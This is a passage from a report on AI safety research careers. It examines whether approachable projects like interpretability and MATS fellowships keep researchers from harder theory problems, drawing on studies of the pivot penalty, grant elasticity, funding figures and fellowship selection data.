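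One researcher was pausing a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, where they would work on model organisms. Their reasons included doing useful alignment work, gaining experience with the most advanced models, and saving money. This was a move to a hard problem by Hubinger's list, but not by Wentworth's standards.

Another was doing what they called "prosaic agent foundations" at MIRI. In this field, "prosaic" describes work that assumes AI will be built with roughly today's methods. This is the kind of job the recruiting argument predicts, but it can't have lasted long, because MIRI's technical research ended that same year.

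A third researcher was trying to break neural networks down into parts. They hoped this would let mechanistic interpretability get started properly, that strong interpretability would then do the same for agent foundations, and that agent foundations would do the same for alignment. They were working almost entirely on the first step and building a team for it. They might never work on agent foundations themselves, but the plan could still work if somebody else did.

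Someone else, asked whether MATS had done any harm, said that without it they would probably have spent more time learning to code, and would also have done some agent foundations work later. MATS seems to have diverted them from agent foundations, but it may well have moved them to another kind of theory, since they added that the coding would not have been useful for ARC. One of the three alumni who said they worked on making AI more capable was, according to MATS, on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model.

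These answers mostly describe where people were in 2024, not what they did during the fellowship. The person at MIRI may have been working on agent foundations from the start. Bergal's stories cover more of each career, and people moved in both directions, as with Wu and Nanda.

The survey also gives a reason to expect people to stay near their first subject. They make contacts at MATS that are probably most useful if they keep working on similar things. Of the alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 63% met a research collaborator there. One had been discussing research with their MATS mentor for almost two years.

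### Looking for moves in publication records

Publication records could in principle show changes of subject for people who never answer surveys, but most people in the records have no second paper. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. To get a usable network, it left out every author with a single paper, which removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564. If safety authors are like the whole group, researchers could compare first and second safety papers for only about one author in five. Some of the rest may have moved to other topics or left research, and others probably helped with one paper and never thought of themselves as safety researchers.

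Authors who keep publishing seem to change topic slowly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares the mix of topics in an author's papers from one period to the next, on a scale where zero means no change. The median was mostly between 0.25 and 0.30 in each of five subfields of AI. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for AI safety.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, which tracks moves between AI, systems and theory, counts both researchers who moved into a subfield and newcomers who published their first papers there as joining it. This makes sense for measuring a subfield's attraction. A study of agent foundations should count people who arrived through approachable projects separately from people who started there directly, because the dispute is about the difference between them.

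### The pivot penalty

There is much better evidence on what happens to scientists in general when they change direction. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, studied 26 million papers from 154 fields, published between 1970 and 2015. (The journal Nature published a later version in 2025.) For each new paper they counted how often it cited each journal, did the same for everything the author had written in the previous three years, and compared the two sets of counts. The size of the change, or "pivot", is

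Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_past‖)

where R_new and R_past are the lists of counts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. If the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, Φ is 0. If it cites none of the same journals, Φ is 1.

Suppose a researcher has cited journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times over three years. A new paper citing only A has a pivot of 0.2. One that cites A equally often with a journal C that the researcher hadn't cited has a pivot of about 0.43, and one citing only C has a pivot of 1. The median for ordinary papers in 2020 was 0.60, so even people who would say they hadn't changed subject often cite quite different journals from one paper to the next.

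Hill and colleagues then counted a paper as a "hit" if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time and those with the largest only 2.2%. Weaker researchers may simply change subject more often, so the team also compared each researcher's papers with that researcher's other work. Papers with the smallest pivots were then 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits and those with the largest 1.8 points less likely, which is still a big difference when the average is 5%. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 93% of the fields, and the drop in impact has been getting steeper for five decades.

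Citations partly measure reputation, which researchers leave behind when they change subject. When the team compared papers by the same person in the same journal, the penalty was about 28% less steep, so reputation and audience may explain some of it but probably not most. The penalty also appears when the judges are far removed from the researcher's colleagues. Patents show it too, and the stock market valued the inventions with the largest pivots 29% below those with the smallest.

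Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1% and top 0.1% of papers by citations. The data therefore don't support accepting worse average odds for a better chance of a breakthrough, a trade that might seem most appealing on a problem with no agreed method. Papers with large pivots did combine earlier work in more unusual ways, but they drew less on combinations that specialists already used. An experimenter who turns to ELK could similarly miss what specialists know and propose a fix that ARC rejected years ago.

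### When something forces the change

Researchers who choose to change subject may differ from those who stay, or may switch when their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at two events that pushed or pulled researchers into new subjects.

The first test used retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, people who were building on it have a reason to look elsewhere. The team compared 146,744 researchers who had cited a paper before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 2.5 percentage points more than the second group's, and its hit rate fell by 0.4 points relative to the second. Among people who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the relative rise in pivot was 3.7 points and the relative fall in hit rate was 0.7. This is good evidence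 that being pushed to move and losing impact go together, but weaker evidence that moving caused the loss, because these researchers had also just lost some of the knowledge their work relied on.

Covid-19 drew researchers into a new subject. Nobody was studying the disease before 2020, and by May of that year it was the subject of 4.5% of all new papers. The median pivot of Covid papers was 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers. Because Covid papers had had little time to collect citations, the team judged each one by how often past papers in its journal had been hits. Covid papers did unusually well on this measure, but the larger the pivot, the worse they did. The 45% of Covid papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in journals with lower hit rates than ordinary papers with median or smaller pivots did. Covid researchers worked in larger teams than usual and with more new collaborators,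 but papers with larger pivots still did worse in large teams and in teams with new members.

Someone who leaves interpretability for agent foundations would probably face the penalty without the premium, since no large audience is waiting for the results.

An independent reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that changing journal preferences or the timing of rewards might explain some of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues had run a version with fields and got similar results. The objection about benefits is harder to answer. Hill and colleagues leave to future work whether someone whose first attempt in a new area fails should give up or stay and build expertise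 there. Their measure compares each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so a researcher who moves to a new subject and stays there soon has small pivots again. The penalty therefore describes the first few papers after a move and is weak evidence about later ones.

AI tools might make it easier to change subject by helping people learn a new one quickly, but so far there is some evidence the other way. *Risky Business*, an article from the physics institute FQxI, describes a study in which James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues examined 41 million papers. Researchers whose papers were written at least partly by AI published over three times as many papers as others, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas.

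### What it costs to pay people to move

A funder can offer money to attract researchers to a neglected problem, but *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that it takes a substantial amount to move scientists even to a marginally different topic. The estimate is based on requests for applications, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) regularly issues to set aside money for research on topics it chooses. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics.

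The paper's online appendix illustrates how small a "small" change of direction is. Myers scored the similarity between a scientist's past publications and each new proposal, using an algorithm that gives most weight to rare terms the two have in common. He estimated that a typical scientist would need to expect about four times as much grant funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. In his example, a virologist has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A very close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. An average next project would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. The virologist would need to expect about four times as much funding to choose the average project over the close one.

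Going from planted secrets to agent foundations is surely a much bigger change of subject than that. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the same research, reports that similarity matters far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

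Some of the obstacles to changing topic in biomedicine wouldn't arise in AI safety. A single piece of equipment for a biomedical lab can cost more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may have to buy new equipment. An AI safety researcher who moves from experiments to theory usually needs less equipment. Myers also lists specialised knowledge, habits of thought and personal preference as obstacles, and these would all apply to someone leaving experiments for ELK.

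NIH staff told Myers that they often use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", where the NIH has no active grants. Scientists presumably like these topics less than others, so his estimate may be higher than the price of an ordinary change of direction. That makes it a better guide to the cost of moving people to hard problems, which established researchers also tend to avoid. The researchers who applied for the targeted grants also appeared to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. A funder could reasonably pay a high price to move a few very good people to a hard problem, even if paying that much for everyone would be unreasonable.

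### When the money stops

Myers measured who applied for targeted grants, not whether they stayed with the new topic afterwards. The little evidence on that is indirect. Route Fifty (2020), in an article about the scientific response to Covid-19, reported that the Ebola and Zika epidemics had each brought only a temporary burst of funding and publications. Researchers may have left the subject when the money ran out, or there may have been less to study once the epidemics ended. The same article described a survey of 2,500 researchers in the United States, Canada and Europe, in which Myers and his team found that 32% had shifted their work towards the pandemic. Danger seems able to move far more researchers than grants can, though closed labs also made it hard to work on much else.

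In a 2018 draft quoted by the American Council on Science and Health, Myers wrote that lasting changes in what scientists study would probably take "much larger, sustained levels of investments". He based this on who applied for grants, not on tracking people after their grants expired.

Good Science Project describes another study, of US labs whose standard NIH grant lapsed for 30 days or more. If it was the lab's only such grant, its staff later earned 20% less than staff at similar labs with continuous funding. The lapse had no effect at labs with more than one grant, apparently because they could move money around. The study isn't about changing topics, but a researcher who takes a single grant to try a hard problem is in much the same position as a lab with one grant. One MATS alum tried working on short-term grants and found it too stressful to continue.

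Researchers who leave approachable work on a one-year grant might do theory for a year, and then many of them might go back. Nobody has tested this in AI safety. A funder could test it by checking what its theory grantees were doing two years after their last payment.

### Someone three months in

If changing subject sets researchers back this much, those who start on approachable work are more likely to stay there, which favours the claim that approachable projects keep researchers away from the hard problems. However, the studies of science as a whole apply only partly to AI safety.

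The pivot penalty shows that experimenters who turn to ELK can expect less recognition, which gives them a reason not to move. For the diversion claim, this matters more than whether they do worse work on ELK, which the penalty doesn't show. Citations are a poor measure of importance, and if Benson-Tilsen is right that the most important problems tend to be illegible, even excellent work on them may get few citations.

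A newcomer also has little to give up by changing subject. After three months in a fellowship, a researcher may have a draft paper and a few contacts, while the scientists in these studies have published for years and often have labs, staff and grants. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was slightly weaker early in careers but still strong. However, even the youngest researchers they studied had published enough to have a subject to move away from, and many fellows have not.

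A physicist who joins AI safety has to learn new methods and a new literature whichever project they start on. Starting in interpretability and then moving to another subject means doing this a second time, which going straight to agent foundations would avoid. The second move is shorter if the first project teaches them something they can use in it. It probably does for a physicist headed for the hard parts on Hubinger's list. For one headed for agent foundations, the mathematics from their degree may be more useful than anything they learn in a fellowship.

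Research on academic careers suggests that researchers may also change subject later on. *Off the beaten path*, a study of which scientists enter new fields, finds that each promotion makes them more likely to do so, perhaps because a secure job makes a risk easier to take. That would fit Ngo's advice to leave the bigger questions until later. But promotion did not make scientists more likely to enter distant fields, and research funding showed no relation to entering new fields as such. Scientists who had moved before were also no more likely to move again, so a first change of subject doesn't seem to prepare them for a second. Researchers at safety non-profits and AI companies also have nothing quite like a tenured professorship to wait for.

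The timing of moves matters when measuring them. As an invented example, suppose 100 people start on approachable projects and 10% of those still on them leave the field each year. In one scenario, 5% of those remaining move to hard problems every year. In the other, 15% move in the first year, and the rate halves each year after that as people have more to lose by switching.

| Moved to hard problems | 5% every year | 15%, halving each year |
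|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5 | 15 |
| After 2 years | 9 | 21 |
| After 5 years | 19 | 24 |
| Eventually | 33 | 25 |

A survey two years after the programme would find more than twice as many people working on hard problems in the second version as in the first, even though the first eventually sends more people to them. Someone who expects AI to be much more capable than people within a few years should prefer the second version, while someone who expects this to take decades should prefer the first. A programme couldn't tell from a single survey which group its alumni resembled. It would have to survey the same people again a few years later and ask both times what they were working on, because employment in AI safety looks the same in both columns.

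## Competition for money, mentors and status

A researcher who wants to leave interpretability for theory needs a salary, a mentor and some prospect that people will read the work. If approachable projects have already taken the money and the mentors, that researcher may stay in interpretability anyway. This is crowding out, in which one kind of work grows by taking people, money, mentors or attention from another.

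Approachable projects take resources from work on the hard problems only when both draw on the same limited pool. Suppose grants for approachable projects rise by $100 million, of which $80 million would never have gone to AI safety otherwise and $20 million comes out of grants for other safety work. If a tenth of that $20 million would have gone to theory, theory loses $2 million. If none of the $100 million were new, it would lose $10 million. But if the extra interest in AI safety also brings theory $5 million it wouldn't otherwise have had, theory gains $3 million overall, even though its share of all the grants has probably fallen.

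### Grants

Grants for AI safety are growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and expects it to spend about $1 billion in 2026. It also expects $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025. The funders with figures for both years total about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because the funders also give through each other, but the total has probably roughly tripled.

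Funding for AI safety could grow much more. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers every cause, so AI safety would get only part of it. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

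So far the field has depended heavily on one donor. In one count of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, 120 credited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as a funder, 10 credited the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credited the Future of Life Institute. A theorist whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to apply to.

However, most of the growth in papers came from people who weren't competing for this money. The team linked five of the nine safety papers from 2019 to a safety organisation, fellowship or funder on its list. For 2026, it linked 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could get. The other 804 had no visible link, and their authors presumably lived on university or company salaries or ordinary science grants. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links, too few to change these results much.

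Hundreds of new authors took up approachable safety problems without taking a grant that a theorist might have had, which is the best evidence against crowding out, at least for grants. The number of papers linked to the field's own institutions rose from five to 150, and crowding out could still have happened among those, where competition depends on what the main funders want.

### What the large funders have paid for

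Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid three others, for which it would set a high bar. It said the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators already knew.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) set a high bar for research on the nature of agency, which is close to agent foundations. Its detailed guide says the topic has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that staff may not be able to tell useful proposals from others. It set the same bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, partly because earlier attempts hadn't made clear progress. Applicants in that area had to argue that the central problems were tractable and that they would get some real-world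 feedback, though they could request three to six months of funding just to work out a plan.

A funder that tells people who could do either kind of work to choose the other kind is diverting them in the sense the critics mean, though Open Philanthropy may have been right to do it. An applicant who had planned to write about agency but proposed an experiment on jailbreaks after reading the advice would be a clear case, and no survey of alumni would detect it.

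Theory closer to real networks did better. One of the eight favourites was estimating how often a model will do something too rare to catch by sampling. Jacob Hilton and Gabriel Wu, who had reached ARC by way of an interpretability bootcamp, had begun to study this there. The theory of what kinds of solution training tends to find was neither favoured nor discouraged, but applicants in that area had to check their claims against real networks. Open Philanthropy thought it more sensible to answer questions about today's models by experiment where possible, but that theory might become necessary once researchers had reason to distrust what an AI tells them.

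The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sought out theorists when it launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. It said in its call that it had deliberately focused on areas the safety community underrates. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the areas from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, with interpretability eighth. More than 800 applications came from 42 countries, and 60 won a share of £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the mathematics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Another went to two Stanford researchers whose training method is meant to make the outcome follow a known probability distribution.

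UK AISI's announcement doesn't break down the funding between theory and experiments, but it does show that money can bring in theorists from outside the field. A Yale economist who takes an alignment grant has probably not given up an interpretability project to do it, and did not need a fellowship first. The programme was also clearly short of money. OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, said its contribution would let the programme fund more of the projects it had already vetted, without changing how it chose them.

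In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution, a new non-profit that combines theory with experiments designed to test it, a grant far larger than either programme. Resolution was still called Sequent when Clark (2026) reported its launch in *Import AI 461* in June. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in guaranteed funding and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the whole of 2024.

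Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it, which is very close to the second hard part on Hubinger's list. Its interests include agent foundations, as one part of game theory, but it will start with only some of its subjects, depending on whom it hires as research directors. So someone who counts learning theory and the study of AI debate as hard problems should think that money for the hard problems has jumped, while someone who counts only agent foundations can't yet tell whether it has.

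### Mentors

Funding can arrive in six weeks, but training a mentor takes years. MATS planned its summer 2026 programme for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and each fellow could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. One mentor, Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 fellows.

Most mentors were trained by earlier mentors, so a subject with many mentors adds more each year than a subject with few. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 mentors in experimental subjects and five in theory, and each trains one new mentor every four years. Both groups grow by 25% a year, and after ten years there are about 930 and 47. If theorists' fellows have more trouble finding jobs and theory grows by only 10% a year, it ends up with 13 mentors, and the ratio widens from 20 to one to about 70 to one. This happens without any mentor moving from theory to experiments. Crowding out in the strict sense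 would require people who could supervise theory to supervise experiments instead, and few people can do both well.

The two kinds of mentoring also lead to different outcomes. In the largest empirical group at MATS, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch dozens of projects in the first week. Fellows try some out before choosing, usually finish with a first-author or joint first-author paper, and often end up working at one of those organisations. The agent foundations mentor settles on a topic with each fellow by the second week, meets them for an hour a week, and looks for people with a high product of philosophical and mathematical skill. On its page for this group, MATS promises neither a paper nor a job.

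### Fellowship places

A programme with a fixed number of places is the simplest case of a limited pool. MATS published unusually full records of how it chose its summer 2026 cohort, and the figures below are from its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Applicants ticked every research track that interested them, so one person can appear in both of the first two columns.

| Stage | Ticked Empirical | Ticked Theory | All applicants |
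|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 | 2,203 |
| Reached the final stage | 638 | 229 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 147 | 75 | 189 |
| Offered a place | 107 | 36 | 126 |

Nearly a third of MATS applicants ticked the box for theory, while agent foundations has 1% or 2% of the field's staff. These figures aren't directly comparable, because MATS's theory mentors also include ARC and ticking a box requires no commitment. They still suggest that there is no shortage of people who would consider working on theory.

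If theory mentors took only people who had ticked Theory, at most 36 of the 126 offers were for theory places. The real number is probably lower. The two tracks' offers add up to 143, so at least 17 offers went to people who had ticked both, and some of them must have joined experimental groups. The supply of places matters most for people who ticked both, since they were willing to do either.

Mentors put 63 people on the waiting list who never got an offer, and 39 of them had ticked Theory. Among people whom at least one mentor wanted, 73% of those who had ticked Empirical got an offer, compared with 48% of those who had ticked Theory. Theory mentors may have ranked more reserves, and some of the 39 may have been waiting for an experimental place. But if half of the 39 were good enough and wanted to do theory, the programme could have filled about 20 more theory places that summer.

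That doesn't show that the experimental fellows took those places. If theory mentors had no more hours to give, cutting the empirical track would not have made room for the 39. The number of places is also growing, and in 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year. Each fellow gets $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, so a theorist who needs little computing should be one of the cheaper fellows to add.

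### What the selection rewards

On the empirical track, a language model scored each application against written criteria, and roughly the top 600 went on to the mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical skill is 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics counts for 7% of the total and the two kinds of engineering for 28%. Before the weighting, MATS multiplied the research skill score by 1.0 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the groups they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

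Two invented applicants are marked out of ten. A mathematician gets 9 for research in a distant field, 10 for mathematics, 3 for machine learning and 4 for software. A machine learning student gets 6 for directly relevant research, 5 for mathematics, 8 for machine learning and 7 for software. Both get 7 for soft skills. The mathematician's overall score is 5.4 and the student's is 6.5.

This is a reasonable way to choose people for an experimental project, and the formula didn't apply to people who were only after theory. But it matters for the recruiting argument, because approachable projects can train theorists only if they admit people with a theorist's abilities, and this formula would admit such people mainly when they can also program. Not all the mentors weighted abilities the way the formula did. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics was the strongest predictor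 of whom the interpretability mentors ranked, but it made little difference to the mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities.

The scores are also a less precise guide to research ability than their decimal places suggest. MATS (2026) concludes that the information it can get from an application explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Over three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them afterwards. A test like that keeps people out of the programme without improving the cohort, and it probably keeps out more theorists than engineers.

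### Jobs

Until this year, a researcher who wanted to move from experiments to theory had almost nowhere to apply. Resolution says it is the first large organisation for alignment theory, and it aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. McAleese found eight people in agent foundations, so even 40 would be five times as many. Resolution advertises for theorists, and for engineers and experimenters who want more rigour, and it pays well above the usual rate at non-profits and universities. This might lower the cost of switching, which Myers found to be high for scientists in biomedicine. But an experimenter who moves there could still work only on experiments.

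A new employer adds fewer researchers to a field than it hires. Resolution's founding team was already working on alignment theory, at UK AISI's alignment team and at Timaeus, a small group that applied mathematics to how networks learn. The organisation admits that funders already struggle to spend money because too few experienced people are available to start new teams, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting them. UK AISI's alignment team had also run the Alignment Project, a programme of small grants. UK AISI once expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but a later notice in its *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. The departures may have nothing to do with this, but one large grant in Berkeley and one fewer round of small grants in London is what we would expect to see if theory projects were crowding each other out.

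Newcomers are the most likely to lose out. Resolution doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs much mentoring, and says that this could reduce the openings for newcomers. New researchers may therefore keep going into approachable projects even as theory gets more money, because the theory jobs are for people who have already learned to do research elsewhere. That fits Ngo's view of how careers should go, but it doesn't help Benson-Tilsen's young theorist, who wants to start on the hard problems at once.

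Projects within an organisation can also compete for a researcher's time, and a bigger budget doesn't add hours to that person's week. Resolution stayed independent of the AI companies partly because it thinks their safety research has narrowed to too few bets, nearly all experimental. Someone who joins a company on the promise of pursuing something different can find it hard to resist the urgent work around them, and Resolution expects to feel the same pull.

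### Publication and attention

Conferences accept more papers as submissions grow. The three main machine learning conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, while their acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%. An extra interpretability paper therefore doesn't directly push out a paper on agents. Theorists may also soon have somewhere better to publish. *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a new journal, says the journal will lean at first towards foundational research, including the theory of agents and formal safety proofs.

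Safety papers do compete for readers' time. Someone who reads two papers a week reads about 100 a year. In 2023 that would have been enough to read every safety paper at the three conferences, including any on agent foundations. In 2026 it is enough for about a tenth of them, so the reader has to choose.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already highly cited. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received roughly 9% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received roughly 17%, while the share going to the least-cited half fell from about 44% to just over 20%. The list of most-cited papers also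 changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans think researchers with too much to read fall back on well-known work, so new ideas rarely get enough attention to spread.

Other things changed over those decades, such as how people search for papers, and citations are an imperfect measure of serious attention. AI safety is still far smaller than electrical engineering, but its papers compete for readers within machine learning, a large field where the subjects with the most papers already have the advantage. Attention is the resource that a growing field is least able to increase, because new researchers add papers as well as readers.

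### A bigger pool or a different standard

Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously chief scientist at UK AISI and before that helped establish the training of models on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution counts his reputation among the reasons it can attract theorists. The largest theory grant recorded in this report therefore went to someone who had made his name partly through one of the field's most successful approachable projects. His co-founder, Daniel Murfet, came by a different route, giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Still, it is hard to imagine a funder committing $160 million in six weeks to people without a track record it could easily assess.

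The best argument that approachable work enlarges the pool is that it produced the results that made AI safety respectable, trained people whom donors trust, and brought in hundreds of researchers who cover their own costs. Theory has had some of the benefit. OpenAI funded a programme whose list of subjects begins with information theory and cryptography, which would have been surprising ten years ago.

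The opposing argument is that theory gets funded only to the extent that it resembles approachable work. Open Philanthropy required claims about training to hold up in real networks, and preferred research on agency to connect with experiments wherever possible. Resolution argued for its own funding partly because theory gives AI systems more ways to check their work, so that researchers can automate more of it. The people who judge proposals also come from approachable work. One of the programme officers for technical safety at Coefficient Giving worked at Apollo, and another did research on robustness and interpretability. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, when their team takes on fellows as junior grantmakers, it looks for relevant papers, earlier mentorship programmes and experience at a safety organisation, which someone who had spent three years thinking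 about agency alone would lack.

Demanding contact with experiments can be reasonable, because theorists disagree about nearly everything, as Kwa pointed out, and a funder needs some way to tell who is making progress. Approachable projects also may not have created this standard. Machine learning researchers have always trusted results over arguments, and they would probably have judged alignment theory the same way without any fellowships. Showing that approachable projects crowd out theory would require evidence that theory proposals did worse with funders as approachable proposals became more common, but the largest recent grant suggests the opposite.

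The standard does count against the work furthest from any experiment, the work Benson-Tilsen most wants people to do. He would spend much more on promising newcomers who want to attack the core problems independently, even if the money had to come out of existing research. With the sums now available, that would hardly be necessary. At the $30,000 a year he suggested for the physics student, 1% of Resolution's guaranteed money would support 36 such people for a year. A grantmaker willing to choose them is harder to find, because nobody could say at the end of the year which of the 36 had been worth funding.

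## Interpretability as a test case

Mechanistic interpretability is the closest thing AI safety has to an experiment on approachable projects, because Neel Nanda set out to make it easy for beginners. He began publishing problem lists and teaching material in late 2022, so people who entered the field that way have had up to four years to move on to something else.

### How beginners got in

One of Nanda's early results shows what a beginner could hope to do. He trained a very small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Then he studied its parameters to find out how it got the answers. He described the result to 80,000 Hours in 2025. The network treated each number as a fraction of a turn around a circle. To add 100 and 50, it turned 100/113 of the way round and then another 50/113, which makes one full turn plus 37/113, so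 the answer is 37. It did the turning with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w sets how far round the circle each step goes. The network then output the answer whose position on the circle matched best. To test this explanation, Nanda deleted everything in the network that shouldn't matter if he was right, and found that this could even improve performance.

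A newcomer could do something similar. The network is small enough to train on a free online computer, the question is well defined, and deleting parts of the network is a quick way to test the explanation. Nanda thought there were many more questions like this. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* he sorted them into topics such as tiny language models, networks trained on puzzles like the addition one, and how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

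He also wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon in January 2023, advising participants to watch a video, copy a ready-made notebook, avoid setting up their own software, and pick a problem that interested them. That spring, a course page at Calvin University directed students to both the hackathon and the list. In March, Jay Bailey published a *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability* so people could sort the problems by difficulty and see which were already taken.

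Bailey had also done Nanda's MATS training, a month of remote study that ended in a short research project. Nanda didn't pick him for the in-person phase, but Bailey said the training helped him decide whether he wanted to do interpretability long term. Even the application was a small, approachable project, since Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem and show him how far they got.

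By July 2025 Nanda thought interpretability was unusually easy to teach yourself. He told 80,000 Hours that it has few concepts to learn, and that academics often make the mistake of reading 20 papers before they try anything. He would rather they did a series of tiny projects and dropped the bad ones after two weeks. He had found that new people with about an hour of supervision a week could often produce a paper for a top conference in three or four months. His interviewer, Wiblin, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

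Nanda's material was not the only reason interpretability grew. In 2023, the first full year after his list, interpretability became the largest safety subject at the main machine learning conferences, but ChatGPT had come out at almost the same time as the list, and nobody has separated the two effects. Chris Olah's striking pictures of what individual neurons respond to had already drawn people to the field, including Nanda.

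### Too many interpretability researchers

The winter 2023-24 MATS programme took 63 fellows from 429 applicants. 52% of their final presentations were about interpretability, and mechanistic interpretability alone accounted for 37%. MATS decided this was too much, and planned to cut the share of mechanistic interpretability in the next programme and take on more work on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. It had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so it worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field.

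This is better evidence of crowding out than the MATS figures for 2026. Money was short that winter, so MATS managers had fewer places to divide among mentors than the mentors wanted. Each interpretability fellow therefore took a place that could have gone to another mentor. But the subjects MATS wanted to expand were mostly experimental too, so someone who thinks the hard problems are in agent foundations would have gained little from the change.

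Eighteen months later Nanda reached much the same view of his own subject. He told 80,000 Hours that newcomers should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". He said this was partly because it is a "nerd snipe", a puzzle clever people can't leave alone, and partly because it has better teaching material than newer subjects such as control and model organisms. He added that interpretability researchers are good at publicising their work and that most other safety researchers are not.

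He thought that many people now doing interpretability would not otherwise work on safety, possibly including himself, but that a bias towards one subject sends people and money to the wrong places. He was concerned that few people seemed excited about actually making AI safe, and named scalable oversight and robustness as subjects that get too little discussion.

Nanda advises people with no strong preference to work on something other than interpretability. But he also thinks that people in AI safety give too much weight to how neglected a subject is, and wrongly assume that researchers are interchangeable. He expects that he would be much less effective elsewhere, even leaving aside what he has learned, because short feedback loops motivate him and other subjects don't always have them. Wiblin found it hard to believe that a 20-year-old could be well suited to interpretability and badly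 suited to control. Nanda admitted he had no experimental data, but his impression was that some very good junior people would succeed almost anywhere, while others are excellent for reasons that don't carry over to other subjects.

### Why newcomers chose it

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post, offers another explanation for interpretability's popularity, which is that the research is useful to the companies that pay for it. The post compares interpretability researchers with space engineers whose work also served the military. Its author was surprised that interpretability had come to dominate alignment until a friend pointed out that AI companies could use it to find inefficiencies inside their models and make them more capable.

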